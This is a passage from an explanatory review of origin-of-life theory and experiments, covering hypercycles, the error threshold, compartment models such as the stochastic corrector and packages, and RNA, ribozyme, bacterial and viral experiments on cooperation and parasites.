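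The metabolic system also doesn't need a regular pattern like the spirals. In the simulations of Scheuring and colleagues, it behaved much the same on uneven surfaces. It also survived parasites in simulated currents that draw molecules out into thin filaments without mixing them completely.

Because parasites can persist without ruining the system, they have time to change. Scheuring and colleagues suggest that one might come to catalyse a useful reaction, help to copy RNA or make material for a membrane. The coalition could then gain members, something that established spirals prevent. But Scheuring and colleagues left simulating this selection to later work, so the idea was a conjecture. Szilágyi and colleagues list several later variants that remained stable, including some with a trade-off between copying speed and catalytic activity and some in which a molecule could catalyse more than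 one reaction.

The metabolic models also assume that raw materials are plentiful and, in most versions, that RNA can copy itself whenever it has enough letters. Scheuring and colleagues used a separate simulation to study how a copier could evolve. It began with random strands five letters long, any of which could be a template or help copy a neighbour. The strands became longer, and their copying became faster and more accurate. Short parasites of about 13 letters persisted beside them without destroying them. In the well-mixed version, the whole population died out. Here faster diffusion did increase the parasites' numbers, because good copiers benefit from staying next to their relatives.

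### The verdict on the hypercycle

In 2017 Szilágyi and colleagues concluded that "the hypercycle does not work; it is evolutionarily unstable". They considered this an old result that no one had overcome, even with spatial structure, and recommended abandoning the model. They found research on metabolically coupled replicators more promising, and some of them developed that research further in 2020 in *Dynamics and stability in prebiotic information integration*.

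Hogeweg, who helped to create the spiral model, agreed in 2025 that hypercycles do not solve the error threshold problem even with spatial structure. Her reason is that the spiral experiments added chosen invaders to a working system, whereas real copying would constantly produce mutants everywhere, including at the spirals' centres. She does not doubt that spirals exist, and her argument does not rest on the continuous models.

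A rough calculation suggests how serious this is. If a centre has about 20 molecules and a fifth of them decay at each step, it makes about four new copies per step. If one copy in 10,000 is an effective parasite, one will appear there every 2,500 steps on average. Neighbouring spirals can take over the space of a dead one, but on a uniform surface this does not create a new centre. The number of spirals therefore falls, and when the last centre is lost, the system dies. Hogeweg says that spirals are a new level of selection but do not themselves replicate. The breakup of spirals on a steep gradient comes closer to replication because it produces new centres.

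The adapting hypercycle of Bratus and colleagues, a more recent case for the ring, has no spatial structure and does not meet this objection.

Hogeweg's later work still places the molecules on a surface but no longer links them in a ring. It starts with a single type of RNA that copies others, together with its parasites, and lets both mutate continuously. The parasites break the population into travelling waves, which give rise to new waves, compete, and die when they collide. Within a wave, selection favours more harmful parasites, but waves with milder parasites produce more new waves. Stronger parasites can also lead to the evolution of better copiers. Parasites that spend more time folded, and so less time being copied, could take on a useful function. The spirals could not achieve this because, unlike the waves, they did not reproduce. However, Hogeweg notes that the model with parasites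 still has an error threshold, so the original problem remains.

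## Does enclosure make the hypercycle unnecessary?

On a surface, a parasitic strand that has ruined one patch can still spread to the next. An enclosure such as a vesicle, a tiny bubble with a membrane, confines the damage. Its contents survive or perish together, so a strand that harms the others also lowers its own chance of survival.

Suppose a selfish mutant doubles its share of the vesicle it lives in, but over the same period the harm it does cuts the vesicle's descendants from eight to two. There are then four times as many mutants as before, while strands in healthy vesicles have multiplied eightfold. The mutant's share of the whole population has therefore fallen, even though it outgrew the other strands in its vesicle.

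Eigen expected enclosure to come after the hypercycle. But if enclosure alone can limit the spread of selfish strands, the hypercycle may never have been needed.

### The exchange of 1980

Bresch, Niesert and Harnasch argued in 1980 that enclosure makes the hypercycle unnecessary. Szostak and colleagues recount that the three proposed a "package model" in which a single copying enzyme serves every RNA in a compartment. *Origin of Life Between Scylla and Charybdis* (Niesert, Harnasch and Bresch, 1981) gives the reasoning. Each member of a hypercycle has to encode a helper for the next member, be a good target for its own helper and, in some cases, take part in making proteins. Selection improves only its quality as a target. In a package, the RNAs all descend from one ancestor and present the same target to the enzyme, so it doesn't copy any of them preferentially. A package that loses one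 of its genes can no longer make the enzyme, and its line ends.

Eigen, Gardiner and Schuster replied the same year that a simple package of genes could not hold the information together. They thought compartments could assist hypercycles but not replace them.

When Eigen and Schuster restated their case in 1982, they agreed that compartments, unlike a stirred solution, let an improved protein benefit the gene that encodes it. But they thought enclosure also creates difficulties. Raw materials have to get in, waste has to get out, and the membrane has to divide in step with the copying inside. Some daughter compartments also get an incomplete set of genes and die, so the system has to multiply much faster than in free solution to maintain itself. They called this a "severe sharpening of the error-threshold condition" and concluded that compartments appeared "as soon as necessary, but as late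 as possible".

When a compartment divides, a daughter may not get a complete set of genes. If the compartment has two copies of each gene, and each copy goes to either daughter at random, a daughter has a 75% chance of getting any particular gene. With two genes, 56% of daughters are complete, which is enough for the line to grow. With four genes, only 32% are complete, so each division leaves an average of 0.63 viable daughters and the line dies out. Niesert and her colleagues called this danger the "fluctuation abyss".

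More copies of each gene reduce the danger, but each extra copy may carry a harmful mutation. Niesert and colleagues simulated packages to find out how many genes could survive both threats. They assumed that one package in 20 perished by accident and that one copy in 200 was a "lethal" mutant that killed any daughter package receiving it. They then raised the rate of parasites, which the enzyme copies as readily as the genes. They counted conditions as viable if packages remained after 1,000 generations in each of three trials.

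| Genes | Highest tolerable rate of parasites per copy | Equivalent error rate per letter, for genes of 100 letters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 0.42% |
| 3 | 20% | 0.22% |
| 4 | 13% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 9% | 0.09% |

They put the error rate of copying without enzymes at 2% per letter and assumed that an early enzyme could improve it tenfold at most, to 0.2%. At that rate, a package could just maintain three genes of 100 letters each. They concluded that life could not have begun with more than three genes, which gives packages little advantage over rings.

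### How the stochastic corrector works

In 1987 Szathmáry and László Demeter returned to the question of whether packages need a ring inside them. Their stochastic corrector drops the assumption that all genes copy equally fast. Szilágyi and colleagues describe a version with two types of template, both of which the vesicle needs for its metabolism. Their numbers x_1 and x_2 follow

dx_1/dt = a·x_1·(x_1·x_2)^(1/4) − d·x_1 − x_1(x_1 + x_2)/C

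dx_2/dt = b·x_2·(x_1·x_2)^(1/4) − d·x_2 − x_2(x_1 + x_2)/C.

Here a and b are the copying rates, with a greater than b, d is the rate of decay, and C limits how many templates the vesicle can hold. The factor (x_1·x_2)^(1/4) is the contribution of the shared metabolism, which is zero if either type is missing. Both types benefit from it equally, so it does nothing to protect the slower one. Dividing each equation by its own x and subtracting gives

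d ln(x_1/x_2)/dt = (a − b)·(x_1·x_2)^(1/4),

which is positive as long as both types are present. The fast type therefore gains on the slow one in every vesicle. If the vesicle never divided, both types would eventually die out.

The vesicle divides before that happens, when its contents reach a certain number. Each template goes at random to one daughter or the other, so the daughters differ from their parent and from each other. Daughters with a good mix grow and divide faster than those with a poor one.

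A small example shows how this restores good mixes. Suppose that vesicles start with six templates and divide at twelve, that each daughter gets six, and that the fast type grows at twice the rate of the slow type. A vesicle that starts with three of each then has about seven fast and five slow templates when it divides. One that starts with four fast and two slow has nine fast and three slow. The chances for a daughter are:

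| Parent's slow templates, at birth and at division | No slow | 1 slow | 2 slow | 3 slow | 4 or more slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6, then 5 of 12 | 1% | 11% | 38% | 38% | 12% |
| 2 of 6, then 3 of 12 | 9% | 41% | 41% | 9% | none |

Even the lopsided parent has some daughters with three templates of each type. Suppose vesicles keep growing and dividing for many generations, with numbers rounded to whole templates, and die only if they lack one type. The population settles into a steady distribution in which about 17% of living vesicles start with three of each. About a quarter of all daughters die, but the population still grows by almost half in each generation. If a vesicle's chance of reaching its next division is also proportional to the product of its numbers of the two types, the share with three of each rises to about 21%. In a single well-mixed pool, the same difference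 in copying rates would reduce the slow type from half of the templates to about 2% in ten doublings.

The correction depends on each vesicle having few templates. If vesicles started with 300 templates of each type and divided at 1,200, nearly all daughters would have between 210 and 260 slow templates, and almost never would one return to 300 by chance. Hogeweg and Takeuchi (2003), in *Multilevel Selection in Models of Prebiotic Evolution*, point out that small populations also tolerate fewer copying errors, so the corrector works best where the error threshold is most severe. They add that Szathmáry and Demeter's model was originally studied without mutations.

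Hogeweg and Takeuchi put vesicles on a grid, let the molecules inside mutate, and tried several rules for when a vesicle divides. Vesicles raised the tolerable mutation rate only if the rule gave them an extra advantage for having the useful molecules. Letting vesicles divide once they were full was not enough, and even with the extra advantage, the benefit was limited.

### Putting the ring inside

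In 2002, Elias Zintzaras, Mauro Santos and Szathmáry compared hypercycles enclosed in compartments with enclosed templates that copy independently, as in the stochastic corrector, and exposed both to harmful mutations. According to Szilágyi and colleagues, both systems could keep their information. The corrector survived at higher mutation rates and settled at a lower burden of harmful mutations, while the enclosed hypercycles reached a higher average fitness.

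The ring is more sensitive to mutation, probably because errors harm it in the same two ways as before, whereas independent templates lose only part of a shared benefit.

The comparison favoured the hypercycles in one respect, because they had only two members and longer hypercycles are more prone to short circuits. Szilágyi and colleagues therefore expect the corrector's advantage to grow with the number of templates.

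Bresch and his colleagues were right on the narrow point at issue in 1980. Templates can coexist in compartments without a ring, and adding a ring makes them more vulnerable to harmful mutations. But Eigen, Gardiner and Schuster's doubt about how much information a package could hold has proved justified.

### Why packages have a limit of their own

In *Package models and the information crisis of prebiotic evolution* (2007), Silvestre and Fontanari re-examined the 1981 package model. Its creators had kept only the 25 most promising packages in each generation to save computer time. Silvestre and Fontanari let the population grow freely, which gives packages their best chance of survival, and followed up to a billion separate lines for each setting.

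Even with perfect copying, a package with n genes needs about n²/2 copying events between divisions, or too many of its daughters will lack a gene. That means about 50 for ten genes and about 5,000 for a hundred. Packages with fewer genes also grow faster, because fewer of their daughters are incomplete. Selection therefore favours simpler packages unless each added gene makes up for the losses it causes. Short circuits similarly favour hypercycles with fewer members.

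Parasites set a second limit. However many copies the enzyme makes, the packages die out if the chance u that a copy is a parasite exceeds 1/n. The reason can be worked out from the number of functional copies. Between divisions the total number of templates doubles, but the functional copies of any one gene multiply only by 2^(1−u), and division then halves them. Their average number per package therefore changes by a factor of 2^(−u) in each generation. Once functional copies are scarce, the chance that a package has all n genes falls by a factor of 2^(−nu) per generation. The number of packages can at most double, so complete packages keep increasing only if

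n·u < 1.

If every error destroys a gene's function, u is 1 − e^(−μL), where μ is the error rate per letter and L is the number of letters in each gene. At an error rate of 1%, a package could hold two genes of about 69 letters each (139 in total), four of about 29 (115) or ten of about 10 (105). The total approaches 1/μ, or 100 letters, as the number of genes increases. If half of all errors were harmless, each total would double, but adding genes would still not raise the total. Silvestre and Fontanari conclude that dividing the message has no advantage.

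This is close to the limit for a single strand, and for a similar reason. The letters of a single strand also survive or perish together, since one error anywhere can ruin the whole strand. A package has spare copies of its genes, so it can survive an error that would be fatal to a single strand, but it still needs every gene and has to keep replacing the copies it loses.

The 446 letters calculated earlier for a ring of four at the same error rate look better, but that figure depends on helpers ignoring faulty copies. In the package model, the enzyme copies parasites as readily as genes.

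Lethal mutants make matters worse, because a package can tolerate fewer than about one per generation. If a package of n genes has to make n²/2 copies per generation, the chance that a copy is lethal must be less than 2/n², which is 2% for ten genes and 0.02% for a hundred.

Silvestre and Fontanari also corrected part of the earlier result. Niesert and her colleagues had found that too much copying between divisions was dangerous because parasites accumulated. This was an effect of their selection rule, which discarded packages that were full of parasites but still viable. Without that rule, only lethal mutants make a high rate of copying harmful.

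Szilágyi and colleagues cite a much higher estimate by Hubai and Kun, who made more realistic assumptions and found that about 100 different genes could have survived in a simple protocell, an early cell-like compartment. This doesn't necessarily contradict Silvestre and Fontanari, whose limit is on the total length of the genes. By their formula, a hundred genes of 100 letters each would need an error rate of about one in 10,000 per letter, far lower than that of copying without enzymes. Enclosure therefore doesn't explain how copying became accurate enough for a protocell to keep that many genes together.

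### Surfaces and vesicles compared

Surfaces and vesicles may differ in how well they withstand parasites, even if neither raises the information limit much. Takeuchi and Hogeweg compared the two in 2009, using a grid on which each vesicle covered many cells and each cell held one molecule. In *Survival of RNA Replicators Is Much Easier in Protocells*, Shah, de Bouter and colleagues (2019) note that Takeuchi and Hogeweg deliberately avoided a numerical comparison because a fair one seemed impracticable. They also object that the vesicles could exchange molecules with their neighbours on the grid, which mixes the effects of enclosure with those of location.

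Shah and colleagues designed their own models to separate the two. Both models contained an RNA that copies other RNAs, its complementary strand, and parasites that arise by mutation and are copied equally fast. Strands mixed freely within small units. In the surface model, the units were sites on a grid, such as pores in a rock, and strands could hop to neighbouring sites. In the protocell model, the units were cells that divided on reaching a set number of strands and never exchanged any. The researchers kept all other rules as similar as they could.

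| | Protocells | Surface |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest copying rate for survival (breakdown rate = 1) | about 3 | about 18 |
| Highest tolerable chance of a faulty copy | 0.36 | 0.075 |
| The same, if parasites copy twice as fast | 0.20 | 0.014 |

For a copier of 100 letters, a 0.36 chance of a faulty copy means an error rate of about 0.45% per letter, and a 0.075 chance means about 0.08%. Protocells therefore make survival much easier, but they still require more accurate copying than Eigen thought possible without enzymes.

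The surface also needed more favourable conditions than protocells did. If strands hopped too fast, the grid behaved like a stirred pool, and if they hopped too slowly, each site died out separately. Even at the best hopping rate, the surface tolerated a faulty-copy chance of only about 0.07, compared with about 0.32 in protocells with the same settings. With fast parasites, the surface model worked only if a site could hold between about 7 and 20 strands, while protocells still worked with 275.

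The size of the protocells' advantage depends on how one models the surface. In the main surface model, copying slowed down as a site filled up. When Shah and colleagues replaced this with a limit on the total supply of letters, the surface needed barely faster copying than the protocells, and its error tolerance rose to a level between those of the other two models. They consider this version unrealistic because strands piled up without limit on a few sites. An older surface model with one strand per site also gave intermediate results. The finding that protocells do better seems solid, but the factor of nearly five is less certain.

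All these models also contain only one useful gene and its complement. They measure how well a copier survives its parasites, but not how well different genes stay together, which is where random division does the most harm.

### Temporary enclosure

Dividing vesicles require a membrane that grows and splits, which would have been difficult for early chemistry to produce. Laurent, Peliti and Lacoste (2019), in *Survival of Self-Replicating Molecules under Transient Compartmentalization with Natural Selection*, show that temporary compartments can be enough. Tides or day-night cycles could repeatedly separate a pool into small compartments and then mix their contents again. *Selection dynamics in transient compartmentalization* (2018) points out that this mixing distinguishes the process from the stochastic corrector, in which compartments stay separate from one generation to the next.

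In the model of Laurent and colleagues, a replicase copies itself and a parasite that cannot copy alone. Let m be the average number of molecules that enter a compartment and x the share of them that are replicases. Suppose that parasites copy very much faster and that each compartment has room for a great many new copies. A parasite then takes over any compartment that also contains a replicase, so new replicases come almost entirely from compartments without parasites. Compartments with only parasites produce nothing. The share of replicases after mixing is therefore close to the chance that a compartment contains no parasite:

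x′ = e^(−m(1−x)).

This share rises towards 100% over repeated rounds if m is 1 or less, but settles at about 20% if m is 2 and about 6% if m is 3. Laurent and colleagues therefore find that replicases remain common only at around one molecule per compartment. That protects a single replicator very well, but a compartment that starts with one molecule cannot hold a set of different genes.

### Mutual help and shared fate

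Members of a coalition may persist because they help one another or because they share a fate. Both are true of an enclosed hypercycle. In a stirred pool, the members of a hypercycle help one another but do not share a fate, so selection does not remove a member that stops helping. Templates in the stochastic corrector share a fate but give one another no special help. They compete for the same materials, and the slow ones survive because vesicles without them fail.

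Mutual help can keep the members of a single pool in proportion, but it needs specific links between them, which selection among single strands does not maintain. When members share a fate as a group, they don't need these links, and selection can preserve any trait that makes the group more successful, including help, because groups that lose the trait leave fewer descendants.

Members share a fate to varying degrees. Frank treats early genomes much like hosts and parasites, and considers how strongly a genotype competes inside its host, how much it harms the host and how readily it moves to another. A strand that can easily move to a new vesicle loses less by ruining its current one.

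A shared fate also works only in a population of groups that differ from one another, where some die and others replace them. Within each vesicle of the stochastic corrector, the fast template keeps gaining on the slow one. A single vesicle that never divided would have no better-balanced relatives to replace it, so its templates would disappear together.

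## What have experiments with RNA and microbes shown?

Laboratory experiments have tested whether different replicators can coexist, whether they can withstand parasites, and how many copying errors they can tolerate. Most address only one or two of these questions, and nearly all supply some machinery that early replicators would have had to make for themselves.

### Spiegelman's shrinking RNA

Sol Spiegelman's group published the classic experiment in 1967. They put RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, in a test tube with Qβ replicase, the protein enzyme that copies it. After the enzyme had copied the RNA, they moved a small sample to a fresh tube with more enzyme and letters, and they repeated this about 75 times. The RNA no longer had to encode anything or infect a cell, so selection favoured the strands that the enzyme copied fastest. By the end, the RNA had shrunk to about a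 fifth of its original length, and the enzyme copied it about 15 times faster.

If copying time is proportional to length, the shortening accounts for only a fivefold gain. The remaining factor of three must have come from changes that made the strand a better template. Mizuuchi and Ichihashi (2021), in *Primitive Compartmentalization for the Sustainable Replication of Genetic Molecules*, call the effect "survival of the shortest" and say it remains a major problem for research on the origin of life.

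The experiment confirms that an RNA strand can benefit from losing its useful parts. It doesn't test how such losses affect a cooperating group, because the researchers kept adding enzyme, so the shrunken RNA could never run out of it.

### Ribozymes that assemble one another

In 2012 Nilesh Vaidya and colleagues built a cooperative network from ribozymes, which are RNAs that act as catalysts. Szostak and colleagues describe how the team started with a ribozyme from the bacterium *Azoarcus* that can be cut into fragments and will join such fragments back together. It recognises the fragments by matching a three-letter guide sequence to a short target sequence. By changing the guides and targets, the researchers controlled which ribozyme assembled which.

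Each ribozyme assembled its own kind in the selfish version and a different kind in the cooperative version. The selfish ribozymes grew faster when the two versions were kept apart, but the cooperative network did better when they were mixed. It also absorbed the selfish ribozymes, which then contributed to its growth. When the researchers cut the ribozymes into more pieces, the pieces still formed cooperative cycles.

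Szostak and colleagues point out that the usual theory of cooperation predicts the opposite, that selfish types will take over the mixture. The theory probably fails here because it describes things that copy themselves. Each ribozyme in this network joins ready-made fragments rather than copying a finished ribozyme, so the network is an autocatalytic set and not a hypercycle.

A commentary published with the experiment nevertheless called it hypercyclic, a mistake that *On the propagation of a conceptual error concerning hypercycles and cooperation* criticises. Some of the ribozymes can also assemble their own kind directly, but this happens alongside the mutual assembly and does not turn the mutual assembly into help with copying.

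The experiment is good evidence that different RNAs can support one another's production, even when selfish versions are present. It provides little evidence about parasites that evolve, because new ribozymes do not inherit mutations from earlier ones. It also does not test tolerance of copying errors, because the sequences came from fragments that the researchers supplied.

### A useful RNA in temporary droplets

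In 2016, Shigeyoshi Matsumura and colleagues tested a way to protect a ribozyme from its parasites. They distributed both among small droplets, let the RNA multiply, selected for ribozyme activity, and mixed the contents before the next round. The ribozyme survived, although faster-copying parasites would have displaced it in a single pool. A variety of parasites that copied at similar rates also persisted in the droplets.

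This confirms that compartments can protect a useful RNA without growing and dividing like cells. But, as Laurent and colleagues note, enzymes supplied from outside copied both the ribozyme and the parasites, and the selection also came from outside. The ribozyme did not have to maintain its own copying system or coexist with a second useful RNA.

### From one RNA to a network of five

Norikazu Ichihashi's group in Japan removed some of this outside help by using an RNA that encodes its own copying enzyme. This "host" RNA is about 2,000 letters long and carries the gene for the main part of Qβ replicase. The researchers put it in water droplets in oil, together with protein-making machinery from the bacterium *E. coli*. The machinery uses the RNA to make replicase, which then copies any RNA in the droplet that has suitable ends.

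Parasites arise in this system without being added. A copying error can delete the replicase gene but leave the ends intact, which produces a short RNA that only a host's replicase can copy.

A parasite wiped out the host in an undivided solution, but in droplets the two rose and fell in turn. In Laurent and colleagues' explanation, parasites, which by one estimate copy about five times as fast as hosts, multiply until few hosts remain, and repeated dilution then reduces the RNA to about one molecule per droplet. A host alone in a droplet can recover, but a parasite alone cannot copy.

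Quanta Magazine (2022) reports that after 43 rounds of copying, or 215 hours, two new lineages, a host and a parasite, had replaced the original RNA. Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022) extended the experiment to 240 rounds, or 1,200 hours, in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*. In each round, the RNA replicated for five hours, and the researchers then diluted the droplets fivefold with fresh ones and stirred them hard enough to make them fuse and divide. A lineage therefore had to multiply about fivefold per round to maintain its numbers.

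Three host lineages and two parasite lineages eventually coexisted. Until about round 190, each host lineage's share of the host population swung between undetectable and nearly 100%. After that, all three stayed above 3%. Two runs that branched off from the main one after about 75 rounds also produced several coexisting hosts and parasites, but with different mutations.

To find out which RNAs helped which others replicate, the researchers let each host make replicase, stopped further protein production, and measured which RNAs that replicase copied. They also simulated the network with each of four members removed.

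| RNA at round 228 | Whose replicase copies it | What usually dies out in simulations without it |
|---|---|---|
| Host 1 | Its own and host 2's | The general parasite |
| Host 2 | Its own | The specialist parasite |
| Host 3 | Mainly host 2's | Not reported |
| Specialist parasite | Host 2's | Host 1 |
| General parasite | All three hosts' | Host 2 and the specialist parasite |

Host 2 helps every other member, but no other member gives it comparable help. Mizuuchi and colleagues say that the network lacks direct mutual help, and they explain the members' coexistence partly by the harm that the parasites do. Host 2 copies slightly faster than host 1 and resists the general parasite better, so it would displace host 1 if the specialist parasite did not hold it back. Without the general parasite, the specialist harms only host 2, and host 1 displaces it.

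This is a different route to coexistence from the hypercycle. The parasites probably act as extra regulating factors, in the sense used earlier, because a host that becomes common also feeds the parasite that limits it. *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity* reports simulations consistent with this, in which one host with a parasite, or two hosts with a parasite, persisted under a wider range of conditions than networks made up only of hosts.

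The evidence for mutual dependence within the network is incomplete. A test-tube experiment confirmed that the specialist parasite disappears without host 2, but the other removal experiments failed because the missing RNAs soon reappeared. When the researchers started again with only the five main RNAs, host 3 died out and the other four lasted for at least 22 rounds. Mizuuchi and colleagues suspect that host 3 depended on another RNA that they had not isolated.

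The network is also less complex than the number of lineages suggests. All three hosts carry versions of the same gene, and the parasites encode no working enzyme. The experiment shows that several RNAs can coexist on a common food supply, but not that they can each carry part of a longer message.

### Two RNAs that need each other

In a separate experiment, the same group did divide the genetic message between two RNAs, as Mizuuchi (2018) describes in *Adaptation, diversification, and increase in complexity of an artificial RNA genome replication*. One RNA encodes the replicase that copies both. The other encodes NDK, an enzyme that makes a usable form of the letter C. The researchers left NDK and ready-made C out of the mixture, so neither RNA could be copied much without the other.

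The second RNA was hard to design because Qβ replicase copied the original version poorly. Mizuuchi improved its copying more than 250-fold by introducing 49 mutations that changed how the RNA folded but not the protein it encoded.

Whether the pair survived depended on how concentrated it was:

| Treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| Start at 10 nanomolar each, dilute fivefold per round | Parasites spread and copying stopped after a few rounds |
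| Start at 0.03 nanomolar each, dilute fivefold per round | Both RNAs were gradually diluted away |
| Start at 10 nanomolar, with stronger dilution in the early rounds | The pair recovered once, then collapsed for good |
| As above, but kept below 0.1 nanomolar from round 18 | Both RNAs were still copying at round 50 |

The parasites were only about 220 letters long. High concentrations gave them more chances to arise and spread, while very low concentrations left most RNAs without a partner in their droplet. In a droplet with a radius of one micrometre, 10 nanomolar corresponds to an average of about 25 copies of each RNA, and 0.03 nanomolar to about 0.08. If the molecules enter droplets at random, only about 7% of the RNAs at 0.03 nanomolar share a droplet with a partner. At 0.1 nanomolar, about 22% do, which was enough in the experiment for the pair to keep up with dilution. Each RNA doubled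 roughly 160 times over the 50 rounds, and a repeat of the experiment gave a similar result.

The partners also evolved. The most common mutations made both RNAs better templates, while the enzymes they encoded stayed about as effective or improved slightly. The evolved pair replicated better than the original pair. But when Mizuuchi mixed an evolved RNA with an original partner, the evolved one took more of the replicase and suppressed its partner. The pair had improved because each RNA became better at being copied and the other caught up. *Sustainable replication and coevolution of cooperative RNAs in an artificial cell-like system*, which reported the experiment, therefore describes the evolution as "seemingly selfish".

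This fits Maynard Smith's objection that selection acts on how well a strand receives help, not on how much it gives. Yet the help persisted through 50 rounds, probably because an RNA with a failed gene could not multiply for long unless its droplet also held a working copy of that gene. The droplets fused and divided in every round, so the same RNAs depended on each other only temporarily.

Mizuuchi and colleagues report that in an earlier transfer experiment, random mutations kept about 60% of host RNAs from making working replicase, but the population persisted. *Survive and evolve, dynamics of cooperative RNA replicators in a compartment*, an account for general readers, also lists robustness to random mutations among the findings. But the researchers did not raise the error rate step by step to find where the pair would collapse, so the result does not locate an error threshold.

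### Joining the partners into one strand

Eigen expected the members of a hypercycle to eventually join into a single chain. Ueda, Mizuuchi and Ichihashi (2023), in *Emergence of linkage between cooperative RNA replicators encoding replication and metabolic enzymes*, looked for this step in the two-RNA system. They let the RNAs reach higher concentrations, which makes accidental joining more likely, and then diluted them 100-fold for a few rounds to stop parasites from spreading. The pair lasted 46 rounds in the first run and 79 in the second. In a control with constant dilution, parasites multiplied and the partners fell below detectable levels.

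Strands with both genes appeared in both runs. The replicase RNA is 2,041 letters long and the NDK RNA is 752, so the joined strand has about 2,800. The researchers sequenced 47 joined strands at the end of the second run. All 47 contained both complete genes, and one they tested could copy itself by making both enzymes.

The joined strands also seemed to have evolved independently. One mutation was present in 89% of them but 38% of the separate replicase RNAs, while another was present in 6% of the joined strands and 55% of the separate RNAs. If the joined strands had formed only in the last round, or while the samples were being prepared, their mutations should have matched those of the separate RNAs.

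Joined RNAs always stay together when a droplet divides. A single joined strand can also start a new population, whereas separate RNAs need at least one molecule of each. This matters because low numbers keep parasites in check. But a longer strand takes longer to copy, and at round 79 joined strands were less than a tenth as common as either separate RNA. Ueda and colleagues therefore showed that RNAs can join and that the joined strand can persist, but not that it displaces the separate RNAs.

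### Bacteria that feed each other

The theory that location protects a coalition has been harder to test with RNA. In 2021 Mizuuchi and Ichihashi noted that no one had demonstrated RNA replication on a mineral surface. Bacteria on an agar plate can be used instead, because they grow outward and interact mainly with their neighbours.

In *Spatial dynamics of synthetic microbial mutualists and their parasites*, Amor, Montañez and colleagues (2017) used two engineered strains of *E. coli*. Each leaked an amino acid that the other could not make, leucine in one case and isoleucine in the other. Without added amino acids, the strains grew together but not alone. On agar, they formed narrow, intermingled patches, because cells too far from the other strain stopped growing.

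With enough of both amino acids in the gel, the strains no longer needed each other. They competed for space and separated into patches that widened as the colony grew. More surprisingly, a moderate supply made the colony spread more slowly than it did with no added amino acids. Simulations suggest that the cells first used the supply to grow into wide single-strain patches, and that when it ran out, many were too far from the other strain to keep growing.

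For two strains that rely entirely on each other, the researchers derived the speed at which the colony's edge should advance:

c = √[D·k·α_1·α_2 / (2(α_1 + α_2))].

Here D measures how readily cells spread, k is the highest density they can reach, and α_1 and α_2 are the strengths of the help each strain receives. The weaker help limits the speed. If the two strengths start equal, making one of them ten times as large raises the speed by only about 35%, and no increase in it can raise the speed by more than 41%.

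The researchers then added a third strain that used one of the leaked amino acids and gave neither partner anything it needed. In stirred liquid, this parasite reduced the partners' growth. Amor and colleagues later say that it killed the partnership, but they report only reduced growth from the liquid cultures. On agar, the parasite did well at first but gradually fell behind at the growing edge. A patch of parasites separated the partners and slowed growth around it, while the edge advanced faster where the partners touched. In simulations, this happened even when the parasite grew 10% faster than the partners.

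This supports the idea that location can protect mutual help, and *Synthetic Ecosystems*, a later review, cites other experiments with engineered *E. coli* that also support it. But the protection depended on open space for the colony to expand into, and the parasite may have survived in the interior after losing its place at the edge. The parasite also came from the laboratory rather than from mutation within the colony, so the experiment doesn't answer Hogeweg's objection that parasites would constantly arise in the worst places.

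Whether the third strain acted as a parasite also depended on conditions. It could break down the antibiotic ampicillin, which kills the other two strains. When the gel contained a lethal dose, all three strains advanced together, and the third kept a roughly constant share of the edge.

Two strains are too few to form the spirals seen in hypercycle models, and bacteria copy their DNA far too accurately for the experiment to test an error threshold.

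### Raising the error rate

Experiments on viruses come closer to such a test. A virus's genomes can share the proteins they encode, so a defective genome can be copied with enzymes from an intact one. In 2005 Ana Grande-Pérez, Esteban Domingo and colleagues gave fluorouracil, a drug that increases copying errors, to cells infected with lymphocytic choriomeningitis virus. The virus gradually lost its ability to infect new cells, although the treated cells still produced large amounts of viral RNA.

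The researchers proposed that defective genomes had driven the infectious ones to extinction, a process called lethal defection. In their model, high doses of the drug caused extinction by making copying fail. At lower doses, copying continued, but defective genomes took over the shared supply of proteins and the infectious genomes died out.

Sharing therefore seems to have made the virus more fragile as errors increased. This agrees with the earlier result that errors count twice when copying depends on other correct strands. It also casts doubt on the favourable assumption in many hypercycle models that faulty copies receive no help. However, the evidence that defective genomes were the cause is partly indirect, because it relies on the model as well as on the loss of infectivity.

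In 2024 Nikolaos Papastavrou, David Horning and Gerald Joyce tested the effect of copying accuracy more directly. They used RNA-copying ribozymes to copy the hammerhead, a small ribozyme that cuts RNA, and after each round they selected the hammerheads that still worked. The population copied less accurately soon lost its function and drifted towards random sequences, while the population copied more accurately kept its function and evolved variants that were easier to copy, though slightly worse at cutting.

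The error threshold predicts this result for a single replicator under selection. The hammerheads did not help one another, and the researchers supplied the copier, so the experiment does not show whether mutual help would have moved the threshold.

### How far do better ribozymes ease Eigen's paradox?

Eigen's paradox would disappear if a short RNA could copy itself accurately enough to survive. None of the ribozymes described here could replicate itself, and early progress was slow. Szostak and colleagues describe a ribozyme from 2001 that was about 200 letters long but could add only about 14 letters to a strand. By 2015, a descendant could copy some strands as long as itself, though not its own sequence. *RNA World Modeling*, by Synak, Rybarczyk and Blazewicz (2022), gives the length of the shortest RNA-copying ribozyme as 150 letters and the error rate as a few per cent per letter.

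With an error rate of 3%, only about 1% of copies of a 150-letter strand would be correct. To survive, the strand would have to replicate about 96 times as fast as its mutants, which is why the paradox looked so severe for long ribozymes.

In 2026 Edoardo Gianni, Philipp Holliger and colleagues reported a much shorter one. Their ribozyme, QT45, has 45 letters and came from a pool of random sequences. It joins three-letter blocks along a template in partly frozen water. It can make its complementary strand from a random mixture of blocks, with 94.1% accuracy per letter. It can also make a copy of itself from the complementary strand if the researchers supply the right blocks. Each reaction yielded about 0.2% of the possible product in 72 days.

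QT45 makes the length half of the paradox much easier to resolve. A useful copier can evidently be much shorter than Eigen's limit of 100 letters, and short copiers may be common enough to arise by chance. But that limit assumed an accuracy of 99% per letter. At QT45's accuracy of 94.1%, a replicator that copies 2.7 times as fast as its mutants can be only about 16 letters long. About 6.5% of QT45's copies would be fully correct, so if every error mattered, it would have to copy about 15 times as fast as its mutants to survive. With a 2.7-fold advantage, it would need an error rate of about 2.2% per letter, compared with 5.9% now.

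Some errors are harmless, so the real requirement is probably lower. The low yield is the more immediate obstacle, because an RNA that makes so few copies in 72 days would probably break down faster than it multiplied. QT45 has carried out both halves of a copying cycle, but it does not yet sustain a population.

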